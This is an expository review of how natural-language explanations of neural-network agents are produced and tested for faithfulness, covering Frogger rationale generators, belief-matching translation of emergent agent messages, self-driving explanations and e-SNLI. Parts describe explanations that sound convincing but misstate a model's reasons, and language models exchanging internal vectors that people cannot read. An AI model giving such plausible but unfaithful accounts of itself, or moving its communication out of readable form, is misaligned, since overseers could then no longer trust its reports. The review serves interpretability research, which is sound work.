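# Natural-language explanations of neural-network agents, and how to test whether they are faithful

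## What an explanation of an agent's behaviour can be faithful to

An artificial agent is a system that observes a situation and chooses actions. A natural-language explanation of an agent explains in ordinary words why it did something or what its internal states hold. Many agents now use a neural network to choose their actions, including game-playing programs, some robots, and the language models that write code or operate a web browser. People ask for explanations of such systems to trace an error, decide how far to rely on the system, or find out whether its behaviour serves an aim its developers did not intend. But a neural network computes with long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly, and it is far easier to write a fluent sentence about those numbers than a correct one.

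Suppose a neural network plays the arcade game *Frogger*, in which a frog has to cross a road full of traffic and then a river of floating logs. The frog steps left, and a caption appears on the screen: "I moved left to avoid the car." *Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that writes captions of roughly this kind, although the agent in that paper looked up its moves in a table of learned values, which is simpler than what most agents do now.

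The network receives the board as numbers that give the locations of the frog, the cars and the logs. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, and the last layer scores each possible move. The frog makes the move with the highest score. The agent's policy is the whole rule that leads from board to move. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer and one position. (Position matters mostly for language models, which compute a separate list for each piece of text.) The caption is the explanation. Nothing yet connects it to the policy or to any activation, so someone has to build that connection and then check it.

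### Plausible and faithful

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion piece about language-processing software, distinguishes two qualities that earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it correctly describes the reasoning that produced the model's output. We can tell that the frog's caption is very plausible without looking at the network, because there is a car on the board, frogs do well to avoid cars, and most human players would have given the same reason.

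An explanation can be completely faithful without being convincing, or the reverse. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of explanation methods, gives an extreme example of each. A printout of every weight in the network would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Asking the audience what they would have based the decision on, then presenting their answer as the explanation of the model, would convince them entirely, but the explanation would have nothing to do with the model.

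Human approval of an explanation therefore measures only its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. In the frog example, a rater looks at the board, the move and the caption, and compares the caption with the reason she would have had for the move. She will mark down a caption such as "I moved left because the third log is short." Yet as Lyu and colleagues point out, an odd explanation may either misdescribe the model or correctly report that the model works in an odd way. Her rating does not show which is the case, and a person looking for faults in the model most needs to know about the second.

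An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to show what a model relied on. When the model's answer is right, the system highlights random meaningful words; when the answer is wrong, it highlights random punctuation. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted words, and their own decisions would improve, but the highlights would still misrepresent what the model relied on.

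A plausible explanation can still be useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for a faithful one. Ehsan and colleagues called their captions rationales, meaning reasons worded as a person would give them for the same action, without claiming that they match the agent's computation. The danger arises when readers assume that they do match. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive account of how the model reached it, and takes the account to be true.

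### Three claims in one caption

Suppose, then, that somebody wants to know whether the caption is faithful. Faithful to what? "I moved left to avoid the car" can carry at least three claims about the network:

- a claim about content: some activation holds the information that a car is close;
- a claim about cause: the car is what produced the step to the left;
- a what-if claim: without the car, the frog would have done something else.

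The caption can be right about one of these claims and wrong about another, though readers probably treat them as one claim most of the time.

Suppose that during training the safest logs were usually on the left side of the river, so the policy learned to move left whenever the frog is on the road. The network still represents the car, because it uses the car's position to decide when to hop forward. The caption then correctly identifies something the network represents, but it is wrong about why the frog steps left, since the frog would still do so if the car were removed. Lyu and colleagues make the general point that a model can encode information without using it. For example, a translation model may represent a sentence's grammatical structure in its activations but not use it to translate. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) bases its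 definition of faithfulness on the same distinction, counting an explanation of an internal state as faithful only if the role it assigns to the state is the one the state actually plays in producing the output.

A different frog steps left when a car approaches and a log lines up on the left. Either alone would have given that step the highest score. It seems fair to call the car a cause of the step, or at least part of the cause. But the what-if claim, that the frog would not have stepped left without the car, is still false because of the log.

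The opposite mismatch is harder to catch. Suppose the cars in one lane arrive on every eighth tick of the game clock, and the network receives the clock reading along with the board. After training, it might step left on every eighth tick and represent nothing about cars. In ordinary play the caption would still predict the frog's behaviour perfectly, because the frog steps left whenever a car comes, but the caption's claims about content and cause would both be false. A researcher could discover this only by editing the game so that a car arrives off schedule.

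Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests rely on the assumption that two models give the same outputs if and only if they reason in the same way. The clock-driven frog bears on this assumption, which Lyu and colleagues reject, surely rightly. Different sorting algorithms, for example, can return the same sorted list through quite different steps. An agent's behaviour can therefore rule out some explanations of its cause, but several may remain possible.

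This ambiguity also helps explain why published measures of faithfulness disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) studies explanations that score or select parts of a model's input, and traces the disagreement partly to differences in what each measure takes the same explanation to claim. Two of the measures it discusses, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, can be applied to the frog with two reasons. Suppose the policy's probability of stepping left is 0.90 on the full board, 0.88 when everything except the car is removed, and 0.87 when only the car is removed. Sufficiency is the drop in probability when the model receives only the part that the explanation selected. A small drop counts as faithful, so "the car" does very well, with a drop of 0.02. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the selected part is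 removed. Here a large drop counts as faithful, so "the car" does badly, with a drop of 0.03. Sufficiency tests whether the car was enough for the move, while comprehensiveness tests whether the move depended on it, and the caption could mean either. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that anyone choosing a measure has to justify the choice by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it leaves things out, and for some inputs those omissions will matter. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore expect that a critic can find a counterexample to practically any explanation method, and they think searching for one is unproductive. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and for which region of inputs. For example, the car caption might be faithful enough on the road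 but not on the river.

### Where the words come from

How far an explanation could be faithful, even in principle, depends on what information went into it. There are three main sources.

Some explanations come from a separate explainer, a second model trained on reasons that people gave. In *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), the explainer for *Frogger* receives the board before the move, the move, and the board after it, but not the policy's scores or anything else from inside the agent. Such an explainer can learn when a human player would mention a car, but it can learn why this policy moved only in so far as the policy happens to respond to the same things as people do. It may also receive information that the agent lacked. Ehsan and colleagues later gave one version of their explainer the entire board, although the agent needed only a small window around the frog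 to play well, so an explanation could in principle cite a truck that was not in the agent's input.

Another source of explanations is the agent itself. The frog's network outputs only moves, so it cannot explain them, but a language model could play the same game and write down a reason for each move. A model's account of its own behaviour is called a self-explanation. The reasoning it writes before its answer is its chain of thought, which can be part of the cause of the answer because the model processes that text again on the way to the answer. A self-explanation may sometimes have the best access to the causes of a choice, since the same network produces both, but *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) sets out why the shared network does not guarantee this. The paper treats the decision as a function of the prompt and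 hidden factors, such as tendencies left over from training, and the explanation as a function of the prompt, the decision and hidden factors of its own. The factor that tipped the decision therefore need not appear in the explanation. The model could write a good reason from the board and the move alone, as the separate explainer does.

A third source of explanations is a verbalizer, a language model trained to describe another model's activation in words. In the natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, the verbalizer is trained together with a reconstructor, a model that tries to recover the activation from the description. The verbalizer receives a single activation, from one layer at one position, and none of the text that the target model was processing.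 It is the only one of the three sources that directly takes in numbers from inside the agent. But it has no information about what later layers do with those numbers, so its description can be right about the activation's content and still be unreliable about what caused the agent's behaviour. Hao, in *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, proposes verbalizing the change between two layers instead, so that the description covers the computation and not just an intermediate state. Because a verbalizer is a language model, it can also produce confabulations, which are specific claims that its source does not support, such as mentioning a truck on a board that has none.

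### No answer key

Researchers usually have no correct explanations of a neural network to compare new ones against. Jacovi and Goldberg note that if people cannot judge faithfulness, they also cannot write correct explanations to train on or grade against. In *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the AI company Anthropic likewise does not check its verbalizer's descriptions directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes. Cheah and colleagues add that correct explanations for one model could not be reused for another, because a phrase that sways one model's decision may not affect another's.

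Psychologists can sometimes tell when a person's explanation of a choice does not fit the choice. Šekrst and Geld recall a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials the experimenters secretly swapped the faces, and many participants then gave reasons for choosing the one they had rejected. The experimenters could tell that these reasons did not fit because they had their own record of each choice. With a neural network, researchers can record every number in the computation, but they lack an interpretation of those numbers, which is what they wanted from the explanation.

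The gap is not equally wide for every claim, though. Whether there was a car on the board is a matter of looking at the board. What the frog would do without the car is a matter of removing it and running the policy again, and Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, build a checking method on this. Their system breaks a drafted explanation of a game-playing policy into separate claims, edits the game state, and drops the claims that the policy's actual choices contradict. If a draft attributes a move to the search for iron, the system can take away the iron-related parts of the state and see whether the move changes. Claims about content and cause are harder, and there researchers depend on indirect evidence. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, accordingly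 describe all existing measures of faithfulness for written reasoning as proxies. The main kinds of test that stand in for an answer key are these:

- A counterfactual test changes one thing, such as the car, and checks whether behaviour and explanation change together.
- Tests of simulatability measure how well a reader can predict an agent's behaviour with the help of an explanation, usually against a reader who has none; *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses this as its definition of faithfulness.
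- Researchers can compare the text with what other methods find inside the network, for instance by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations to see how behaviour changes.
- A reconstruction test checks how much of an activation a reconstructor can recover from the description, and scores it by the fraction of variance explained (FVE): 0 for always guessing the average activation, 1 for perfect recovery.
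- In a planted-answer test, researchers first give a model a hidden aim or a piece of information that they know about, and then check whether the explanation brings it up.
- Where agents send each other messages made of numbers, researchers can compare what a listener would come to believe from the message with what a listener would come to believe from its translation.

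## Translating an agent's messages by the beliefs they cause

Some agents send messages to other agents while they work, so they produce something like language before anyone asks them for an explanation. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) tried to translate such messages into English. One test case is a driving game in which two cars must reach their goals on a small grid of roads without colliding, although neither can see the other. At each step, the network that drives a car receives the car's position and goal, a memory vector from the previous step, and the other car's last message. It then computes a score for every possible move, a new memory vector, and a message of 64 numbers.

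Training rewards the cars only for how well they drive. Nobody specifies what the 64 numbers should mean, so the cars develop a private code, which Andreas and colleagues call neuralese. The code might give exact coordinates at every step, or it might only signal when a car enters and leaves the intersection. We could easily tell which if the messages were in English.

Translation software usually learns from parallel text, meaning the same sentences in two languages, and no such text exists for neuralese. Messages sent in the same situation can differ in meaning, so we can't make up for this by putting people and agents in the same situations and pairing each vector with the phrase people use most often where the agent sends it. In their talk slides, Andreas and colleagues give the example of two speakers who face the same difficult formula. One responds "not sure" and the other responds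 "yes", so the two responses occur together in the records despite their different meanings.

### Meaning as a belief

Andreas and colleagues define a vector and a phrase as having the same meaning if a listener would form the same belief about the speaker's situation after receiving either one. This definition applies to both vectors and phrases because it requires only the probability that the speaker would send the message in each situation.

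Let s be the speaker's situation, c what the listener can observe for itself, and z the message. Bayes' rule then gives the listener's belief:

β(s | z, c) = p(z | s) · p(s, c) / Σ p(z | s′) · p(s′, c)

The sum runs over every situation s′ that the speaker could be in. To compare the belief from a vector z with the belief from a phrase w, the method uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

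KL = Σ β(s | z, c) · log [ β(s | z, c) / β(s | w, c) ]

The divergence is 0 when the two beliefs are identical and grows as they move apart. It is infinite if the phrase rules out a situation that the vector leaves open. A phrase may fit in one context and mislead in another, so the final score q is the expected divergence over contexts:

q(z, w) = Σ p(s, c | z, w) · KL

The weights p(s, c | z, w) are larger for situations in which the agent is likely to send z and a person is likely to say w. The translation of z is the phrase with the lowest q. Translation from English into neuralese works the same way.

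Summing over every possible situation would take too long, so the method estimates q by sampling:

1. Draw many pairs from the game, each made up of a speaker's situation and a listener's view.
2. For each pair, draw a distractor, which is another situation the speaker could have been in, given the same listener's view.
3. Weight each pair by the probability that the agent would send z there times the probability that a person would say w there, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
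4. Compute the divergence for each pair over just two situations, the real one and the distractor.
5. Take the weighted average of these divergences as the estimate of q.
6. Repeat this for every phrase on a fixed list, and keep the phrase with the lowest score.

Two small networks supply the probabilities. One imitates the agent's messages, and the other learns from human data which words people use in which situations.

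In a small example with invented numbers, the other car may be approaching the intersection, inside it or past it, and the listener considers all three equally likely. The agent has sent a vector z, and there are two candidate phrases for translating it.

| Message | Chance of use when approaching / inside / past | Listener's belief: approaching / inside / past |
|---|---|---|
| vector z | 0.10 / 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.80 / 0.10 |
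| "in intersection" | 0.03 / 0.15 / 0.02 | 0.15 / 0.75 / 0.10 |
| "going" | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 |

People rarely type "in intersection", but when they do, they are in the intersection with probability 0.15 / (0.03 + 0.15 + 0.02) = 0.75. The divergence from the belief the vector causes is 0.1 · log(0.10/0.15) + 0.8 · log(0.80/0.75) + 0.1 · log(0.10/0.10), or about 0.011 with natural logarithms. For "going" it is about 0.46. These divergences are also the values of q because this example has only one listener's view. "In intersection" has a much lower q, so it is the chosen translation.

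Pairing by co-occurrence would give the opposite result, matching z with "going" even though that phrase gives the listener no information. In the situations where the agent sends z, people say "going" 50% of the time and "in intersection" 12.5% of the time.

### The right belief or the right action

Andreas and colleagues use an example about shapes to explain why a translation should match beliefs, even though the listener's actions are what keep the cars from colliding. One language has separate words for a square, a hexagon and a circle. Another has only "few" for the square, which has few sides, and "many" for the hexagon and the circle. A speaker sees one of the shapes and sends a word, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. The square and the hexagon are large, and the circle is small.

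The most accurate translation of "hexagon" in the poorer language is "many", but it leaves the listener split between hexagon and circle, so the listener may pull the wrong lever. "Few" gives the listener the completely false belief that the shape is a square, yet it guarantees the right lever because squares are large.

Andreas and colleagues accept that matching actions would be reasonable if the only goal were for people and agents to work together smoothly. They chose to match beliefs because they also wanted users to understand the system. This is again the difference between a useful explanation and a faithful one, where a faithful phrase correctly conveys what the message indicates about the speaker's situation.

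*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) later reported a similar gap between success and shared meaning in trained agents. The agents invented signals in a game where the sender sees the state of its environment, the receiver acts, and both get the same reward. The sender never sees which action the receiver took. Every population learned to earn the full reward, but in some of them the agents interpreted the signals differently. For example, one agent could use a signal for state 1 while its partner used it for state 2, and each could still learn which action earns the reward when the other sends it. Reward alone would not have revealed this mismatch until a newcomer arrived. A newcomer who hears the signal from both agents has no consistent meaning to learn, and populations with mismatched interpretations failed to coordinate with new partners. Shared interpretations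 reliably emerged only with at least three agents who could all interact with each other.

### Two propositions

Proposition 1 of the paper shows that matching beliefs also limits how much reward is lost in translation, in a simplified game with one message, one action and a reward between 0 and 1. The listener is rational, meaning it picks the action with the highest expected reward under its belief. If q is at most D, a listener who gets the translation earns, on average, at most √(2D) less than a listener who knows the original code. With D = 0.02 the loss is at most √0.04 = 0.2, so a pair of agents that earns 0.9 in its own code would earn at least 0.7 through the translator.

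The proof has three steps:

- Pinsker's inequality converts the KL divergence into total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs give to any event. After averaging over contexts, the distance is at most √(D/2), which is 0.1 when D = 0.02.
- Take the action that the native listener would choose and evaluate it under the translated belief. Its expected reward changes by at most 0.1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1.
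- The listener with the translation may choose a different action, but only one that looks at least as good under its own belief. Evaluating that action under the original belief costs at most another 0.1, which makes 0.2 in total.

The proof is a little loose in treating the contexts that count towards q as the same contexts in which the players collect rewards, because q gives more weight to contexts where a person would also have used the phrase. The bound is best read as applying where the two sets of contexts are weighted alike.

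The guarantee also weakens quickly as D grows. In the intersection example, "in intersection" could reduce the reward by up to 0.15, while "going" could reduce it by up to 0.96, almost all of it. Once D reaches 0.5, the bound allows the entire reward to be lost. The hexagon example therefore doesn't contradict the proposition, because the divergence between certainty about the hexagon and an even split between hexagon and circle is log 2, or about 0.69.

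Proposition 2 covers the case where people use different strategies. In the driving game, for example, some might report absolute positions and others relative ones. If no phrase belongs to more than one human strategy (the disjointness condition), one strategy has phrases that match the agent's messages exactly (q = 0), and the phrases of every other strategy have q above 0, then the translator will always choose phrases from the matching strategy, however few people use it. A co-occurrence method would tend to choose the majority's phrases instead.

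Andreas and colleagues think the disjointness condition often holds naturally, for instance when some people tell colours apart by lightness and others by hue. They also offer a weaker version, in which strategies may share phrases as long as they don't use the same phrase in the same situation. The other assumption, that some human strategy matches the agent's, seems harder to satisfy.

### Colours, birds and cars

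Andreas and colleagues tested the method on three games. In the colour game, both players see two colours, and the speaker tells the listener which one is the target. The bird game uses photographs of birds instead. For the driving game, they recorded pairs of online workers who drove through "thick fog" and could send messages of one to three words. They collected 382 of these games and kept 100 for testing.

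The main test measures belief by giving a listener a translated message and two possible situations, then asking which one the speaker was in, so chance accuracy is 0.50. For translations into English, the listener is a "model human", a simple statistical model of how people connect words with situations. It made the same judgment as real people 83% of the time for colours and 77% for both birds and driving. Random guessing would agree with people about half the time, so the model is a usable but rough substitute for them.

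The random baseline picks any message from training, and the direct baseline picks the message that most often occurs in the same situations. The table gives the share of correct guesses.

| Game | Agent to agent, no translation | Person to model human, no translation | Agent to model human: random / direct / belief | Person to agent: random / direct / belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.50 / 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.50 / 0.70 / 0.73 |
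| Birds | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.50 / 0.57 / 0.75 | 0.50 / 0.55 / 0.60 |
| Driving | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.50 / 0.45 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.45 / 0.61 |

Belief matching beat both baselines in every game and in both directions. On colours, the model human did slightly better with the agent's translated messages (0.86) than with people's descriptions (0.83). Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agent had found a better strategy than the people in the dataset and that the translation preserved it. For one pair of birds, the best translations were "large bird", "black wings" and "black crown", which suggests that the agent tells birds apart by coarse features such as size and colour.

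The driving results are much weaker. The model human was right 57% of the time with the agent's translated messages and 77% with messages that people wrote, so the translated messages gave about a quarter of the improvement over chance that human messages did. In the other direction, the agent was right 61% of the time with translated human messages and 85% with another agent's messages, or about a third of the improvement. The agents' own score of 85% shows that a single message often doesn't reveal where the other car is.

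A second driving test measured the agent's behaviour as it drove alongside a replay of a human player and received translations of that player's recorded messages. The replayed car did not respond to the agent's messages, so this test covers only translation from English into neuralese. Average reward was 1.54 with belief matching, 1.49 with the direct baseline and 1.35 with random messages, compared with 1.93 for two agents using their own code. The completion rate was 0.67 for both belief matching and the direct baseline, and 0.64 for random messages. Since random messages did almost as well, the completion rate is a poor measure of translation quality.

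There is good evidence that translation preserves much of the content for colours and birds. However, the translator and the model human both learned how people use words from human training data, so they could share the same mistakes. The only check on this is the measured agreement with real people. For driving, the method recovers some of the content, but individual translations are not reliable.

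### What a correct translation leaves open

This test applies to only one of the three claims a caption can make about an agent, the claim about content, and it covers only what a message indicates about the outside world. It does not show how the network computed the message. For example, if the clock-driven frog sent a particular vector on every eighth tick, the best translation might be "car coming", even though nothing in its network represents a car.

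Another simplification is that the imitation network receives the agent's current situation but not its memory. If a message reflects something that happened five steps ago, the method can translate it only as a statement about the present.

The result also depends on the list of phrases. The method always returns the phrase with the lowest q, even if that phrase is a poor match. If the agent sent exact coordinates but no player had ever typed coordinates, the translator would still produce something like "in intersection". A reader who saw only that phrase would conclude that the agent signals when it enters the intersection. Printing q next to every translation would at least help readers see when nothing on the list fits.

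The method also does not test what the receiving agent does with the message, because it defines the listener as an idealised reasoner. This gap matters again because language models have started to exchange vectors. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys systems in which one model passes internal numbers directly into another model's computation. In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), for example, the sender transmits its last-layer activations instead of the text they would have produced.

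Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested whether the receiver uses the content of such messages. They replaced the sender's message about a maths problem with one it had produced for a different problem. On a set of competition problems, communication raised the accuracy of a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by 15 percentage points. With the swapped messages, the gain was still 8.33 points, so only 6.67 points depended on information about the problem being solved. The sample was only 60 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the 6.67 points is 0.42 to 12.50. On these figures, even a perfect translation of the messages would leave more than half of the gain unexplained.

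On easier arithmetic problems, the same model's accuracy fell by only 1 point, but this small change combined two larger, opposing effects. Zhang and Emu found that a message about the wrong problem lowered accuracy by 6.17 points, and that the correct content then added 5.17 points.

### Later translators

Belief matching requires a set of situations to sample from and a list of phrases to choose from, so it is hard to see how it would apply to two language models working on a maths problem. Later researchers have mostly tried other methods.

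In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication*, Levy, Paradise and colleagues (2025) translated messages from a picture game. A sender sees a photograph and emits six symbols from an alphabet of 64, and a receiver has to pick the photograph out of ten. Their translator learned from the recorded messages and a separate set of English image captions, with nothing to link a message to a caption. They describe this as the first translation of such messages without parallel data, and they list *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas and colleagues, 2017) among the works that did use parallel data. Andreas and colleagues said that they had none. Both descriptions are defensible, because the 2017 method doesn't need matched sentences but does require data on the situations in which people used each phrase.

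Levy and colleagues scored each translation against captions that people had written for the same photograph. On BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale up to 100, the translations averaged between 6.08 and 9.21, depending on the version of the game. Messages from untrained agents scored 0.07, so the translator was using information in the trained agents' messages. On a separate measure of how well a text fits the photograph, the best version scored 0.19, the untrained agents 0.15 and human captions 0.29. The translations often got the main object right but added details that were not in the photograph. One ended with "and a mouse" although the photograph contained no mouse. Levy and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of caption lengths in the training data.

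Captions are a questionable standard for judging translations because they record what people find worth mentioning. Levy and colleagues suspect that when all ten photographs show the same kind of object, the agents signal features such as angle, background and object size. A translation such as "seen from the left" might then be correct but score badly, because few captions mention the angle. As a better check on faithfulness, they propose translating the English back into symbols and testing how much of the original message is recovered, which is a form of reconstruction.

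*Neural Babel*, a UniReps blog post about a smaller experiment, comes closer to having known correct translations. A speaker network saw five objects and a subset of them chosen by a known rule, such as "red and circle", and sent 12 numbers to a listener network, which identified the chosen objects with 99.56% accuracy. A translator trained on the correct rules recovered the exact rule only 38.17% of the time, or 43.24% if any rule that picks out the same objects counts. Many of its errors were grammatical. Only 61% of its outputs were meaningful rules, and 70.81% of those picked out the right objects. But messages for the same rule also differed considerably, which suggests that they carried other information too, perhaps about the particular objects shown, and that the rule is therefore an incomplete translation of the message.

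In *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation*, Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont (2026) build a partial dictionary of an agent's messages rather than translating them into sentences. Their algorithm groups messages by a property of the image, such as a shape, and looks for symbols that stay the same within a group but not across all groups. The dictionary links these patterns of symbols to properties. This method doesn't invent details, but it can only find properties that the researchers thought to list.

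Any such dictionary may also work for only one pair of agents. Levy and colleagues trained agents on the same game from different random starting points and found that translation quality for the same images was uncorrelated between runs. They conclude that each run produces its own language.

Researchers can also avoid the need for translation by giving the agents English from the start. In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) trained agents to describe their observations in natural language and to interpret each other's descriptions. These agents outperformed agents that had invented their own codes, and they adapted better to new partners. However, a description of what an agent observed doesn't explain why it acted as it did.

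## Explainers trained on human rationales

People can usually say why they made a move in a game, and a neural network can learn to imitate what they say. In 2017, Ehsan and colleagues used this idea to attach reasons to the moves of a *Frogger* agent:

1. Twelve players from three continents thought aloud as they played. The players then matched their own transcribed remarks to their moves, which gave 225 pairs of a move and a reason.
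2. From these pairs the researchers wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences. The board before the move, the move itself and the board after it determine which rule applies. For example, one rule might generate remarks about dodging a car when the frog steps away from one.
3. They applied the grammar to every possible combination of board, move and resulting board on a map. They kept 20% of the examples under each rule for testing and duplicated the rest until every rule had 1,000 training examples. To discourage memorising, they blanked out a random 30% of the rows in each training board.
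4. On these examples they trained an encoder-decoder network, a design from machine translation. The encoder turns the two boards and the move into a list of numbers, and the decoder turns that list into a sentence, word by word.
5. To score an output, they used BLEU to find the most similar sentence that the grammar could generate, and looked up its rule. The output was correct if the same rule had generated the test sentence. They discarded outputs whose best BLEU score was below 0.7 on a scale up to 1.

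They repeated this on three maps with different densities of cars and logs. The majority baseline always uses the map's most common rule.

| Obstacles on the map | Trained network | Majority baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.777 | 0.168 |
| 50% | 0.687 | 0.204 |
| 75% | 0.80 | 0.178 |

The network learned when each kind of remark is appropriate, but on the middle map it chose the wrong kind almost a third of the time. The test boards came from the same map as the training boards, so the figures don't measure how well it would do on a new map.

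### What the training rewards

The answer key in this experiment is the grammar, which imitates the players. Training adjusts the network to maximise

Σ log p(sentence | board before, move, board after)

summed over the training examples. The agent's policy does not appear in this expression, so the way the agent chose its move can't affect the score. If two agents make the same move on the same board, the explainer gives both the same reason. Suppose one frog steps left because of a car, and the clock-driven frog steps left because it is the eighth tick. An explainer with a perfect accuracy of 1.00 would say "I moved left to avoid the car" for both frogs, and it would be wrong about the clock-driven frog every time.

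In 2019, Ehsan and colleagues replaced the grammar with players' spoken explanations. Their version of *Frogger* paused for 10 seconds after each move and switched on the player's microphone. Software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct it. Sixty players supplied over 2,000 explanations. The researchers then trained two versions of the explainer. The focused-view version received only a window of 7 by 7 squares around the frog. The complete-view version received the whole board, with a 20% chance of a dummy value in each square to make the network generalise. Both versions also received the frog's position, its latest move and the number of lives left.

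The two versions could give different reasons for the same move. When the frog stepped right, the focused-view explainer mentioned cars to the left and in front. The complete-view explainer's reason was that the frog wanted to be more central, to have more time to react to cars from either side. For a step down, the complete-view explainer described a plan to line up a jump across three logs, but the agent looked up its moves in a table and did not plan jumps. The explanations differed because the explainers received different inputs, so the difference is not evidence about the agent.

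Unscripted speech doesn't follow a fixed set of grammar rules that the rationales could be checked against, so the researchers had people rate them. In the first of their two rating studies, human players made the moves, so the raters were judging explanations of moves that no AI agent had made.

Ehsan and colleagues wrote that their rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process of an agent". They had already argued in 2017 that rationales are still useful, because people often lack access to their own reasons too. When pressed, people make up a plausible explanation, and listeners still gain some insight from it. Rationales are also easy for non-experts to follow and quick enough to accompany an agent in real time. Where accuracy matters, the researchers suggest supplementing them with other methods.

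The comparison with people is probably weaker than it looks, though. When a player invents a reason, listeners can often guess the real one because the player plays like other people. Learning algorithms do not learn to play *Frogger* the way people do, which is partly why Ehsan and colleagues chose it.

### Giving the explainer part of the computation

One remedy is to give the explainer something the agent computed. Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, tried this with a controller network that predicts a car's acceleration and change of course from dashboard video. They call an explanation introspective if it draws on the system's internal state, and a rationalization if it only justifies the output afterwards.

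The controller divides the image into a grid of 12 by 20 regions and describes each region i with a list of 64 numbers, xᵢ. It gives each region an attention weight αᵢ, with all the weights adding up to 1, and passes on only the weighted sum:

y = Σ αᵢ xᵢ

A region with a weight near 0 therefore has almost no influence on the driving, while a region with a large weight may have some. The explainer is a separate network that receives the controller's two predictions along with visual information. The researchers compared three ways of supplying the visual information:

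- With strong alignment, the explainer receives the controller's own weighted sums.
- With weak alignment, it has its own attention weights, and training penalises the KL divergence between these and the controller's weights.
- For rationalizations, it has its own weights and no penalty.

All three versions learned from the same sentences, written by online workers who watched 6,984 videos of people driving, imagined themselves as driving instructors, and described what the driver was doing and why. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are observers' rationalizations.

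In one clip, the controller attended to the car in front, and the aligned explainers described that car as moving slowly. The rationalizing explainer omitted the car and described the controlled vehicle as turning right. Across the test set, the best weakly aligned version scored 69.52 on CIDEr-D, a measure of overlap with human-written text, compared with 66.09 for the best strongly aligned version and 61.99 for rationalization. Human judges accepted 66.0% of the weakly aligned explanations, 64.0% of the rationalizations and 62.4% of the strongly aligned explanations. They judged only 250 video intervals, so each score differs from the next by about five intervals, which could easily be chance.

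Both measures score explanations by their agreement with human observers, so they test plausibility. The strongly aligned explainer depends most directly on the controller, yet the judges liked its explanations least. Kim and colleagues suspect that the controller attends to places where a stop sign could be, and that this leads the explainer to make mistakes. If so, aligning an explainer more closely with the controller can make its explanations less convincing.

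Alignment also restricts only which regions the explainer attends to. A car and a traffic light may fall in the same region, and the explainer will mention whichever an instructor would have mentioned. Kim and colleagues note that even a region with a high weight may have no effect on the driving. They propose filtering out such regions in later work.

### One network for the decision and the reason

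Other researchers have trained a single network to produce both a decision and its explanation. Some of the most careful tests of this approach use language tasks, where people can check whether a reason is correct. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) builds on a dataset of 570,000 sentence pairs. A model has to decide whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Workers saw each pair with its correct label and explained in writing why it was right. For instance, an adult who holds a stick can't be "empty-handed", because holding a stick takes a hand.

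A network can often guess the label from words in the second sentence alone. On 100 test pairs, a network that never received the first sentence got 66 labels right but wrote only about 7 correct explanations. A correct explanation is therefore some evidence that the network used both sentences, though it may still have picked the label from the second sentence alone.

Camburu and colleagues then compared two kinds of network. One kind chooses a label and then explains it, while the other writes an explanation first, and a separate network predicts the label from that explanation. They graded the explanations by hand on the same 100 pairs. For the label-first network, they counted only the 80 pairs it had labelled correctly.

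| Order | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label first | 83.96% | 34.68% |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 49.8% |
| Explanation first, with attention to individual words | 81.71% | 64.27% |

The label-first network was about as accurate as one that gave no explanations (84.01%), but even when its label was right, roughly two thirds of its explanations were wrong. BLEU did not reveal this, since the network's explanations scored 22.40, close to the 22.51 that explanations by different people scored against each other. This is also a reason for caution about the overlap scores in the driving study.

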